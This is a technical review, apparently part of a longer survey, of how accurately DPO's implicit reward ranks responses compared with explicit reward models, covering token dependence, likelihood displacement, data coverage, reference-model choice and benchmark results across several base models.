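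The accuracy of 0.02 is far below the theorem's 0.5, probably because of how the responses are worded. Two of the disagreeing originals begin "My judgement:", and no agreeing original begins with "My", so training lowers the probability of "My" as an opening word. This penalises the agreeing paraphrases, which should win, because both begin "My response would be", while the disagreeing ones begin "I lean toward". The experiment shows that a token can outweigh the meaning of a response. But the figure of 0.02 depends on a few handwritten sentences, and paraphrases with entirely new openings might have scored closer to 0.5. In the same researchers' larger comparison on chat data, where GPT-4.1 wrote the paraphrases, accuracy fell much less.

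The base models contained the information that the implicit reward did not reflect. Before any preference training, Razin and colleagues computed $u^*$ from each model's representations of the original responses and applied it to the paraphrases. It ranked all the paraphrases correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the models with only pretraining.

### Other possible causes

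The implicit and explicit rewards differ in more than their treatment of tokens. Razin and colleagues' test with explicit reward models that use every position of the response is evidence against unfinished text as the cause of the gap between the two on paraphrases and translations. They also trained an implicit reward without the reference model, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, using the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the same general chat dataset. It behaved much like the standard version, and the gap remained.

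However, both tests used only one base model and one training set, and dropping the reference model did help in Swamy and colleagues' comparison on Reddit summaries. Razin and colleagues also concede that intermediate representations could distort the reward when the last token changes the meaning of the whole response.

A third kind of reward, the generative reward model, takes the prompt and the response, followed by a question such as whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. It has the same unembedding matrix and softmax as the implicit reward, yet it ranked the Persona paraphrases perfectly. Next-token probabilities can therefore give a reward that follows meaning when they are computed after the complete response. The implicit reward seems to go wrong because it scores the response's own tokens.

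### When the preferred response loses probability

With fixed hidden representations, a training step on a single pair of one-token responses can't lower the probability of the preferred token. In ordinary training, however, both responses' log-probabilities can fall while the margin between them grows. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred responses become less likely on average even though the loss has fallen. The lost probability goes to other responses, so displacement is benign if these are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

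They used the Persona dataset again, this time with one-word answers. They first fine-tuned each base model on the preferred words with supervised learning, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten randomly chosen prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred word before DPO and after its largest fall.

| Base model | Training preference | Probability of the preferred word | Words with a different meaning that gained |
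|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When models were trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", how far the probability of "Yes" fell depended heavily on the base model, and it fell most in the largest model. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes" with a space in front. But when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning also became more likely.

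The explanation lies in how training moves the hidden representation. For one-token answers, it moves in the direction $U_{y_w}-U_{y_l}$, the difference between the unembedding rows of the two words. Any other word $z$ then gains in proportion to

$$\langle U_z,\; U_{y_w}-U_{y_l}\rangle$$

apart from a term that is the same for all such words. Suppose each row of $U$ is a single number that measures how negative a word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the representation by −0.5, towards less negative words. The scores change by 0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". "No" gains 0.25 on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains 1 on "No". Training also changes the rows of $U$, which pushes "No" back up, so the net result depends on which effect is stronger.

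The implicit reward depends on these changes because it is the log ratio of a word's probability after training to its probability before. OLMo-1B's drop from 0.85 to 0.01 gives "No" a log ratio of about −4.4, while every word that became more likely, including "Yes", has a positive one. The reward therefore ranks "Yes" above "No", even though its accuracy on the training pair is 100%.

The same mechanism can also spread a preference to tokens with similar meanings. If "Sure" lies near "Yes" in the unembedding matrix and "Nope" near "No", then preferring "Yes" to "No" raises "Sure" relative to "Nope". Theorem 2 excludes this route. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that responses similar in meaning to the preferred one became more likely in its experiments. Implicit rewards can therefore reflect meaning when the whole network trains.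 But the paper also found that updates from different preference pairs interfere with each other, and suggests this as a possible cause of displacement.

For longer responses, the hidden representations at every position matter too. *Unintentional Unalignment* measures their effect with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden representations before each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

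$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score's formula is closely related to the token-pair sum above, but it is applied to the chosen response itself and sets all the coefficients to 1. Razin, Malladi and colleagues justify this simplification because they found that the coefficients are mostly positive for three base models and two preference datasets. This is some evidence against the later account of paraphrases, which depends on negative coefficients. Both can be true if negative coefficients arise mainly where different words could fill the same place in a sentence, which happens more often between paraphrases than between arbitrary responses.

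To test the score, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs with low, medium or high CHES scores. In every model they tried, sets with higher scores caused more displacement. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the similarity of the final hidden representations, did not predict displacement. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Almost all the inner products between hidden representations are positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to $\langle H_w,H_l\rangle$.

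The most serious result concerns safety training. The researchers had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train each model to prefer refusals among its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for the Gemma model and from 74.4% to 33.4% for the Llama model. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented this drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss did. The score depends on the base model's representations, so a pair that is safe for one base model may cause displacement in another.

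Displacement also occurs outside these experiments. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it and proposes changing the divergence that holds the policy near the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls it a critical issue. Researchers disagree more about the cause. *LeanPO* (2025), which applies preference training to video-language models, lists limited model capacity, interference between tokens and poor supervised fine-tuning. Any of these may make displacement worse, but the single-prompt experiments show that none is necessary, since it also occurred with one-token answers and in models without the fine-tuning step. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), earlier work found that DPO depends strongly on the fine-tuned model it starts from and tends to lower rejected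 responses more than it raises preferred ones.

### New prompts with familiar responses

*On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) gives the strongest theoretical result in favour of the implicit reward. It proves that the reward can generalise well to new prompts when the responses are the same as in training. In one of its examples, a model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it would make a given statement, and should say "Yes" only to cautious ones. The two possible responses never change, so the model has to recognise whether the statement is cautious.

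For one-token responses and fixed hidden representations, a training pair changes the reward margin of a new pair in proportion to

$$(e_{\bar y_w}-e_{\bar y_l})^\top(e_{y_w}-e_{y_l})\;\langle h_{\bar x},h_x\rangle$$

where $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The first factor is 2 if both pairs prefer the same token to the same other token, −2 if the preference is reversed, and 0 if they have no token in common. The second factor is the similarity of the two prompts. With a first factor of 2, a cautious statement raises the margin of other cautious statements. With a first factor of 0, nothing happens, and this is the case that Theorem 2 covers. The two results are therefore consistent, and they differ only in which pairs they test.

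Im and Li assume that the prompts form pairs of clusters, one pair for each trait or value that the model has to learn. The clusters must be compact, and different traits must lie in perpendicular directions in the space of hidden representations. Tokens may recur across traits only to a limited extent. If there are $K$ traits and $Q$ training examples in each cluster, then with high probability the share of wrongly ranked new pairs is at most

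$$2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

This bound shrinks towards zero as $Q$ grows, but very slowly. Even with a single trait, each cluster needs more than five billion examples before the bound falls below 1 and begins to exclude anything. Im and Li present it as a simplified version of a tighter bound. It is best read as support for the general pattern that more examples per trait help and more traits make learning harder.

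Their experiments on Llama-2-7B support that pattern. After they subtracted a component common to all the prompts, the average representations of different Persona traits were nearly perpendicular, as the theory assumes. They then trained all the model's parameters on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traits. The reward margin grew more slowly with more traits, on both training and test statements.

The perfect accuracy on new prompts in Razin and colleagues' Persona experiment also fits this result. Razin and colleagues consider unseen responses the more realistic case, and they are right about open-ended chat, where long answers hardly ever recur word for word. But a reward for yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions is much closer to Im and Li's setting. Most applications fall between these cases, with familiar tokens in new combinations, and neither theorem covers them.

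### What a better base model can repair

A base model with better hidden representations can help the implicit reward recognise new prompts. Im and Li point out that representations with more dimensions can have perpendicular directions for more traits, which is one way a larger model could help. When training updates the whole network, an unembedding matrix that places synonyms close together can also carry a preference from one word to its synonyms.

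But the implicit reward still depends on tokens even when the representations are better. In the Persona experiment, $u^*$ separated the paraphrases almost perfectly in every base model, yet the implicit reward ranked nearly all of them wrongly. An explicit reward model benefits directly from a better representation because it computes its score from the representation of the finished response, while the implicit reward benefits only as far as the better representation changes the probabilities of the right tokens.

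A base model that already gives the right answer a high probability can make one part of the problem worse. If the model in the one-token example gave "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.05, training on the same pair would change the reward of "Sure" by −0.85 instead of −0.2, up to the common factor. "Sure" would still tie with "Nope", but it would fall further below its starting point. Varied wording in the preference data would address this more directly than a stronger base model, because training raises the score of each synonym that appears among the chosen responses.

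This account predicts that implicit rewards should fall furthest behind explicit ones when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. When the subject changes, the explicit reward model can't rely on its representations either, so it should have no clear advantage. Razin and colleagues compared the two on six base models, and their results broadly fit these predictions, but in some tests on unfamiliar subjects the implicit reward was clearly more accurate. Reliance on tokens doesn't explain this, and they leave the question to future work.

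## The view that mismatched data and reference models are to blame

Lin and colleagues, citing two earlier papers, suggest that an implicit reward may also be inaccurate because the model's features do not suit the preferences it has to learn, as a result of different training data or a different architecture. If this is right, the same base model could yield a good reward from one preference dataset and a poor one from another. They did not test the idea separately, and they concede that they could not control for differences between their base models, whose pretraining data are not public.

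### What the two cited papers tested

One citation in Lin and colleagues' paper is garbled. The reference list gives the title as *When is RL better than DPO in RLHF?* and the year as 1972, but the venue as a short-paper track of a 2024 conference. The same three researchers presented a short version of *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) in that track, so this is almost certainly the paper Lin and colleagues meant.

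Li and colleagues used small artificial problems instead of language models. In the simplest, a prompt is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, the four possible responses have the numbers $a = 0$ to 3, and the true reward is

$$r(s,a) = (a+1)\cos(\pi s) + \frac{2\sin(\pi s)}{a+1}$$

The explicit reward model is given the two features, $(a+1)\cos(\pi s)$ and $\sin(\pi s)/(a+1)$, and has to learn only their weights, whose correct values are 1 and 2. The policy also computes its scores as a weighted sum of two features. In one condition these are the same as the reward model's, and in the other Li and colleagues swapped the sine and the cosine. They trained on 20 comparisons and measured how far each policy's average reward fell short of the best possible. A second problem used small neural networks and 50 comparisons.

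| Shortfall in average reward | DPO | Reward model, same prompts | Reward model, ten times as many extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy has the reward's features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Policy has different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

The swap widened DPO's deficit against the reward model from 0.02 to 0.20, but it also left the policy unable to express the true reward. At $s=0$ the true reward rises by 1 from each response to the next, whereas the policy with swapped features can only produce steps in the ratio 6:2:1. The explicit reward model kept the correct features. This is therefore the case Shi and colleagues analyse, in which the reward model is adequate but the policy is not. It is better evidence for a limit on expressible rewards than for a separate problem of mismatch.

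Li and colleagues also derive an error bound that has one more term for DPO than for reinforcement learning with a reward model. The extra term comes from judging a policy only on the responses in the dataset. But an upper bound can't prove that DPO does worse, and they derive this one for $\beta=0$, where the implicit reward is zero for every response and DPO could not learn anything.

The other source is *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then trained it on SafeRLHF, whose response pairs are labelled for safety and helpfulness. The preferred response was the more helpful one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. To reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the preference data, they fine-tuned the model further on safe responses from SafeRLHF and repeated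 the preference training.

| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO after SFT on Alpaca | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| PPO after SFT on Alpaca | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The additional fine-tuning raised the safety rate after DPO by 16.4 percentage points, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a better match between model and data. Part of the gain may come from a safer starting point. Elsewhere they report a safety rate of 52.1% for a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, probably this second model before DPO. If so, DPO added about 14 points to the first model and about 20 to the second, so the better match would account for only around 6 of the 16 points. The additional fine-tuning also seems to have changed both the policy's starting point and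 the reference model, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

PPO's helpfulness score rose by 2.8 with the same additional fine-tuning, slightly more than DPO's 2.6. A poor match between model and data therefore also affects methods without implicit rewards. Xu and colleagues also removed pairs whose two responses had the same safety label, which raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8% to 95.8% but made the model less helpful. In this experiment, removing those pairs improved safety more than bringing the model closer to the data did.

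Neither paper measured the ranking accuracy of the implicit reward or compared language models with different architectures. Lin and colleagues' claim about training data has some experimental support, but their claim about architectures depends on the swapped sine and cosine.

### Why the source of the responses matters

A preference pair is on-policy if the model being trained generated both responses, and off-policy if they came from elsewhere, such as another model or a person. Public preference datasets are off-policy for almost every model trained on them.

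Suppose a base model normally answers a question in prose, and the dataset compares two bulleted lists written by another model. The DPO loss depends only on the log ratios of the two lists. Training may also change the rewards of prose answers, but the loss does not measure whether those changes are right. If the trained policy still writes mostly prose, its reward is least certain for the answers it usually gives.

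When the chosen and rejected responses in off-policy pairs come from different models, training can also raise the probability of one model's style instead of teaching the policy what makes that model's answers better. An increase of 0.05 in the average log-probability per token adds 10 to the log-probability of a 200-token response. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is a reward of 1, which predicts a 73% preference over a response whose probability has not changed. Such a reward could rank held-out pairs from the same two models well and still be useless for ranking two of the policy's own answers.

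In a test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that both DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs could overrate responses missing from the preference data. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO limited the effect of this error because it samples responses from the policy and applies the KL penalty to them, including those missing from the preference data. DPO applies its penalty only through the log ratios of the responses in the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism of DPO and proposes a separate KL term to correct the problem.

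### The coverage condition

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask how well the data must cover the possible responses for DPO to have a guarantee. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. Global coverage then means that there is a constant $C$ such that, for every policy under consideration and every prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

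Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail completely if any policy is allowed to favour a response that the reference model almost never produces. This can happen even if DPO's reward is accurate for the responses that the reference model does produce.

The counterexample has three responses, of which the reference model produces only $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 for each of these, the two errors cancel in every comparison, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But with $\beta$ at 0.1, an error of −0.01 multiplies a response's probability by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905. The policy therefore gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ only 90.5% of the probability they should have, and the remaining 9.5% goes to $y_3$. The reference model never produces $y_3$, so the KL divergence is infinite.

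A language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, which makes the result less dramatic. If the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of $10^{-20}$, the KL penalty is about 0.4 in units of reward. The implicit reward of $y_3$ is more seriously wrong:

$$0.1\times\log\frac{0.095}{10^{-20}} \approx 4.4$$

If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a response that nobody has judged has by far the highest implicit reward. The reference model gives it such a small probability that even a modest probability under the policy produces an enormous log ratio.

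RLHF avoids this outcome if its reward model has bounded outputs, which developers can ensure by clipping or normalising them. If no output exceeds $R$ in absolute value, Song and colleagues show that the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$. The data then have to cover only policies within that distance of the reference model, which is a weaker condition than global coverage. The limit can still be loose. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ it is 20, and the policy can make a response up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as it is under the reference model.

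If global coverage holds and the implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, DPO's policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This bound is too loose to be useful for a real language model, because there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and $C$ is at least that large unless the policy class excludes policies that favour the least likely of them. The theorem shows what can go wrong, but a developer can't use it to check whether a dataset is good enough.

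### Why coverage is not enough

Gopalan and colleagues object that DPO might never return the bad policy, since Song and colleagues prove only that it exists. For a tabular policy, this doubt is justified. A training step on $y_1$ and $y_2$ raises the score of one and lowers the other's by the same amount, while the score of $y_3$ stays the same. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ start out equally likely, training can only lower the probability of $y_3$ from its initial $10^{-20}$.

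Because a transformer's parameters are shared across responses, training can shift probability to responses outside the data. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on correct and incorrect solutions to competitive programming problems. After one pass over the data, the model produced many meaningless snippets of code and solved no problems, although the SFT model had solved 15.2% of the test set. This resembles the failure in the counterexample, but it doesn't prove that poor coverage was the cause.

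Gopalan and colleagues also object that good coverage does not guarantee success. In their three-response example, $C$ is at most 3, yet DPO can make the policy worse. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which also requires an accurate implicit reward. No policy in the example's class has an accurate implicit reward, so $\varepsilon$ can't approach zero. Coverage is sufficient only when the policy can express the true reward and training finds it.

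The data also don't have to include every good response. Song and colleagues consider policies whose scores are weighted sums of a few features. Let $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Their paper gives weights of 10 and 1, which would make $y_3$ the worst response, but their argument treats it as the best. Reversing the weights gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. Moving from $y_1$ to $y_2$ changes the features exactly as moving from $y_2$ to $y_3$ does, so we can infer from comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_2$ that $y_3$ is better still. With $\beta=10$ and a uniform reference model, the best policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.20, 0.31 and 0.49. The probability of $y_2$ correctly falls from 0.33 to 0.31, even though $y_2$ won its comparisons.

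A simulation with 100 responses and 16 features showed the same pattern. The data compared only the first 50 responses, but DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not among them. Song and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with 500 responses and no shared features. Probability still moved to unseen responses, but it did not favour the good ones. The same dataset can therefore cover the relevant responses for one base model and not for another, depending on what the responses' representations have in common in each model.

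### Training closer to the policy's own responses

If the mismatch hurts, a penalty on the policy's own responses should help even without new preference labels. Song and colleagues tested this with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds to DPO a KL penalty on responses the policy generates during training. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for Pythia-1.4B and from 44.4% to 50.5% for Pythia-2.8B. The KL divergence from the reference model fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the 1.4B model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the 2.8B model.

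They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models. On MT-Bench, which scores conversational answers out of 10, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Both raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.0%, DPO to 28.4% and HyPO to 30.7%.

These results support the claim that DPO's penalty is too weak outside the dataset. They are less informative about the implicit reward, because HyPO may improve the policy simply by keeping it close to a good starting model. HyPO also performed worse than PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that an explicit reward model may generalise better, an advantage that coverage doesn't explain.

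*WPO* (2024) keeps the off-policy pairs but gives more weight to those that are more probable under the current policy. It reports the best results from mixing on-policy and off-policy pairs, and finds that on-policy data matter more for the rejected responses than for the chosen ones. This makes sense, since lowering the probability of an answer the policy would never give does little to improve the policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones has a limited effect. The findings are compatible, because a rejected response can be a useful example of the policy's own mistakes whether it is bad or only mediocre.

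Xu and colleagues went further by having the model write new responses to the SafeRLHF prompts, labelling them with an explicit reward model and repeating the process. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after four. However, the helpfulness score stayed near −3, compared with 1.69 for PPO. Each round also used the previous round's policy as its reference model, which weakens the penalty. If every round learned the same reward $r$ exactly, four rounds would give

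$$\pi_4(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{4r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A single round with a quarter of the original $\beta$ would produce the same policy. The improvement over the rounds may therefore have come partly from greater freedom to move away from the SFT model.

On programming problems, the same approach did not improve on the SFT model. For Code Llama 34B on introductory problems from the APPS benchmark, the share solved within five attempts was 38.6% after SFT, 34.2% after iterated DPO and 44.4% after PPO. The labels were nearly perfect because they came from running the programs on test cases. But the pairs were not fully on-policy, because Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response when none of the model's attempts was correct. On the hardest problems, the policy could therefore learn to tell its own programs from the dataset's without learning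 what made a program correct.

### Using a different reference model

A developer can also change the reference model without changing the data. The implicit reward then no longer starts at zero, because the policy and the reference model already assign different probabilities to the responses. For example, a policy might initially give the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The log-probabilities for the two alternative reference models are invented.

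| Reference model | Chosen | Rejected | Reward margin at the start | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the base model | −42 | −40 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Model that favours the chosen response | −35 | −45 | −1.2 | 0.77 |
| Model that favours the rejected response | −45 | −35 | 0.8 | 0.31 |

The weight determines how strongly the first training step acts on the pair. A reference model that already agrees with the judge makes the task harder, since the policy has to favour the chosen response more strongly than that model does to get a positive margin. If the reference model disagrees with the judge, the policy ranks the pair correctly before training. If the true margin is only 0.35, training will make the chosen response less likely relative to the rejected one.

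A better reference model should therefore help to the extent that its preferences between responses reflect their quality. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* found that a stronger reference model can improve the trained policy, but only if it is similar to the model being trained. The calculation suggests that similarity matters because two unrelated models may assign different probabilities to a phrase or format for reasons that have nothing to do with quality, and all of these differences enter the reward.

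*Pre-DPO* (2025) obtains a compatible reference model by running preference training twice. The policy trained in the first run becomes the reference for a second run, which starts again from the original model. Pairs that the first run learned well start the second with a negative margin and so receive more weight, while pairs that it failed to learn receive less. The method improved results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, both tests of instruction following.

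But if both runs learned exactly the same reward, the second would end at the policy that a single run would reach with half the $\beta$. One would have to compare the method with ordinary DPO at this lower $\beta$ to tell whether the weighting of pairs or the weaker penalty is responsible. The choice of denominator also matters if someone later uses the final policy as a reward model. Its log ratio to the original model includes what both runs learned, while its log ratio to the guiding model includes only what the second run added.

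### Different tokenisers and model families

The DPO loss needs only one number from the reference model for each response, the log-probability of the whole text. The policy and the reference model can therefore have different tokenisers, provided that each receives the text in its own tokens and chat format. They need a shared tokeniser only if the reward is to be divided among individual tokens.

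The larger difficulty is the general disagreement between models from different families. Suppose two responses of 200 tokens are equally good, but the untrained policy gives the first a log probability 0.1 per token higher than the reference model does, while the two models agree on the second. This adds 20 to the first response's log ratio and, at $\beta=0.1$, 2 to its reward. Before any preference training, the implicit reward would therefore predict that 88% of judges prefer the first response. Training has to correct such errors as well as learn the preferences. When the reference model is a copy of the base model, the tendencies they share cancel in the log ratio.

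Using a trained implicit reward to score text from another model family is much less of a problem. The policy and reference model still come from the same family and share a tokeniser, so the ratio of their probabilities is well defined for any text. The reward may still be unreliable, because the responses are off-policy for the model that scores them.

### Using a small model's reward to steer a large one

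Mitchell and colleagues (2023) combine models of different sizes in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They multiply a large model's next-token probabilities by the ratio between a small model's probabilities after and before fine-tuning:

$$\tilde\pi(v\mid x,p) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{large}}(v\mid x,p)\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{small}}^{\mathrm{tuned}}(v\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{small}}(v\mid x,p)}$$

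Here $p$ is the text so far and $v$ is a possible next token. The models must share a vocabulary, because the formula compares their probabilities for the same token. If DPO trained the small model, the ratio equals $\exp(r_v/\beta)$, where $r_v$ is the token's share of the implicit reward. The large model thus takes the place of the reference model in the closed-form solution.

This substitution would be exact for complete responses. Multiplying the large model's probability for each response by the small model's ratio, then rescaling once over all responses, gives the best policy for that reward with the large model as reference. But the technique rescales at every token, and the right adjustment to a token depends on how the reference model would continue. In the earlier maths example, the best adjustment at the choice of solution method is a factor of about 69 for the weaker model and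 1.2 for the stronger one. Using the small model's ratio would make the large model choose that method far too often. This is harmless if the method is the only good one, but it would suppress other methods that only the large model can carry out.

Mitchell and colleagues found that adding a small model's fine-tuning to a large pretrained model in this way made the large model's answers more helpful and more factual without training it. They also report that a larger pretrained model mainly improves factual accuracy, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mainly improves helpfulness. Much of what fine-tuning changes therefore seems to carry over between models of different sizes in the same family. But we can't tell how accurate the small model's reward is from the quality of the combined answers, because the large model's own knowledge contributes to them.

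The large model can write several complete answers, with the small model's log ratio used to choose among them. This avoids the need for a shared vocabulary and the token-by-token distortion, but the small model then has to score answers that it may have been very unlikely to write, including correct solutions by methods it can't follow.

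## How accurate implicit rewards are on different base models

To test how the log-ratio form itself affects accuracy, a researcher can train an explicit and an implicit reward from the same base model on the same preference pairs, then compare how accurately they rank the responses in new pairs. Lin and colleagues did this with three base models and Razin and colleagues with six. The explicit reward model was usually more accurate on unfamiliar responses, but the difference varied with the base model and the training data, and the implicit reward was more accurate on some code and mathematics tests.

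### Three base models and three preference datasets

The first systematic comparison, by Lin and colleagues, used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model separately on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and on two human-labelled datasets, HH-RLHF and Arena. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its training source and on pairs from five other datasets. The figures are ranking accuracies averaged over three training runs.

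| Base model | Training data | Same source: explicit | Same source: implicit | Other sources: explicit | Other sources: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3% | 74.6% | 62.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 64.1% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1% | 81.2% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7% | 75.3% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
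| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5% | 79.9% | 69.0% | 67.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8% | 81.1% | 64.6% | 62.6% |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 70.7% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6% | 81.7% | 69.2% | 66.4% |

On pairs from the training source, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of runs, which is nearly a tie. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of runs. Across all tests on unfamiliar data, the implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst.

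A limit on which rewards the policy can express does not easily explain this pattern. If the network could not represent the judges' preferences, it should also have fallen behind on held-out pairs from the same judges, but there the two rewards tied. This suggests that they fit the preferences about equally well but generalise differently to new data.

The lead is less uniform than the 90% figure implies. In Lin and colleagues' results for Gemma-2B on each test set, the explicit reward model won only 11 of the 15 comparisons on other sources. The 90% figure is therefore probably based on averages over the five datasets. The average lead for Gemma-2B is also smaller in these detailed results, at 2.1 points instead of the 3.7 in the table above, perhaps because they come from different runs. Training settings also affect the implicit reward's accuracy, which ranged from 78.1% to 80.5% across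 different learning rates, values of $\beta$ and lengths of training in a trial with Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback. The researchers chose the settings using the two Gemma models and one dataset, then applied them everywhere.

They also tried to separate two kinds of unfamiliar data, using only Gemma-2B. In one test they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, labelled by the same people. In the other they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward model did better in both tests. We would expect its lead on new responses to familiar prompts if implicit rewards depend on wording, or if they are less accurate when another model wrote the responses. Its lead on news articles fits the token-level account less well, because that account predicts no clear advantage when the subject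 changes, though summarising news is much closer to summarising Reddit posts than code is to chat.

In the iterative training of Gemma-2B, the explicit reward model's advantage carried over to the policy when that model was used to select the training pairs. Almost all of the difference in win rate against GPT-4 arose in the first of the two rounds. After that round, the win rate was 13.56% with the explicit reward model and 11.02% with the implicit reward.

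The accuracy of implicit rewards on RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses covering chat, safety and reasoning, depends a lot on the training data. These results are all for Gemma-2B.

| Training data | Whole benchmark: explicit | Whole benchmark: implicit | Reasoning: explicit | Reasoning: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 56.3% | 60.1% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 68.5% | 61.6% | 70.3% | 65.0% |
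| UltraFeedback | 69.4% | 63.8% | 83.0% | 71.7% |

With the same base model, the explicit reward was 11 points better than the implicit reward on reasoning after training on UltraFeedback, and nearly 12 points worse after training on Arena. A fixed limit in the base model can't produce this reversal, so the result supports the view that the match between model and data matters. It is also a reason not to judge a base model's implicit reward from a single dataset. Arena has only about 22,000 conversations, and none of the three training sets was designed to teach reasoning.

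### Six base models, with new wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues tested the claim that implicit rewards depend more on a response's tokens than on its meaning. They used instruction-tuned models from three families: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They trained each model on 2,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and tested it on held-out pairs, on the same held-out pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses, and on pairs about mathematics and code. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems. The figures are averages over the six models, with three runs each.

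| Test set | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Trained on UltraFeedback: implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit | Trained on RewardMATH: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.487 | 0.475 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 | 0.467 | 0.433 |
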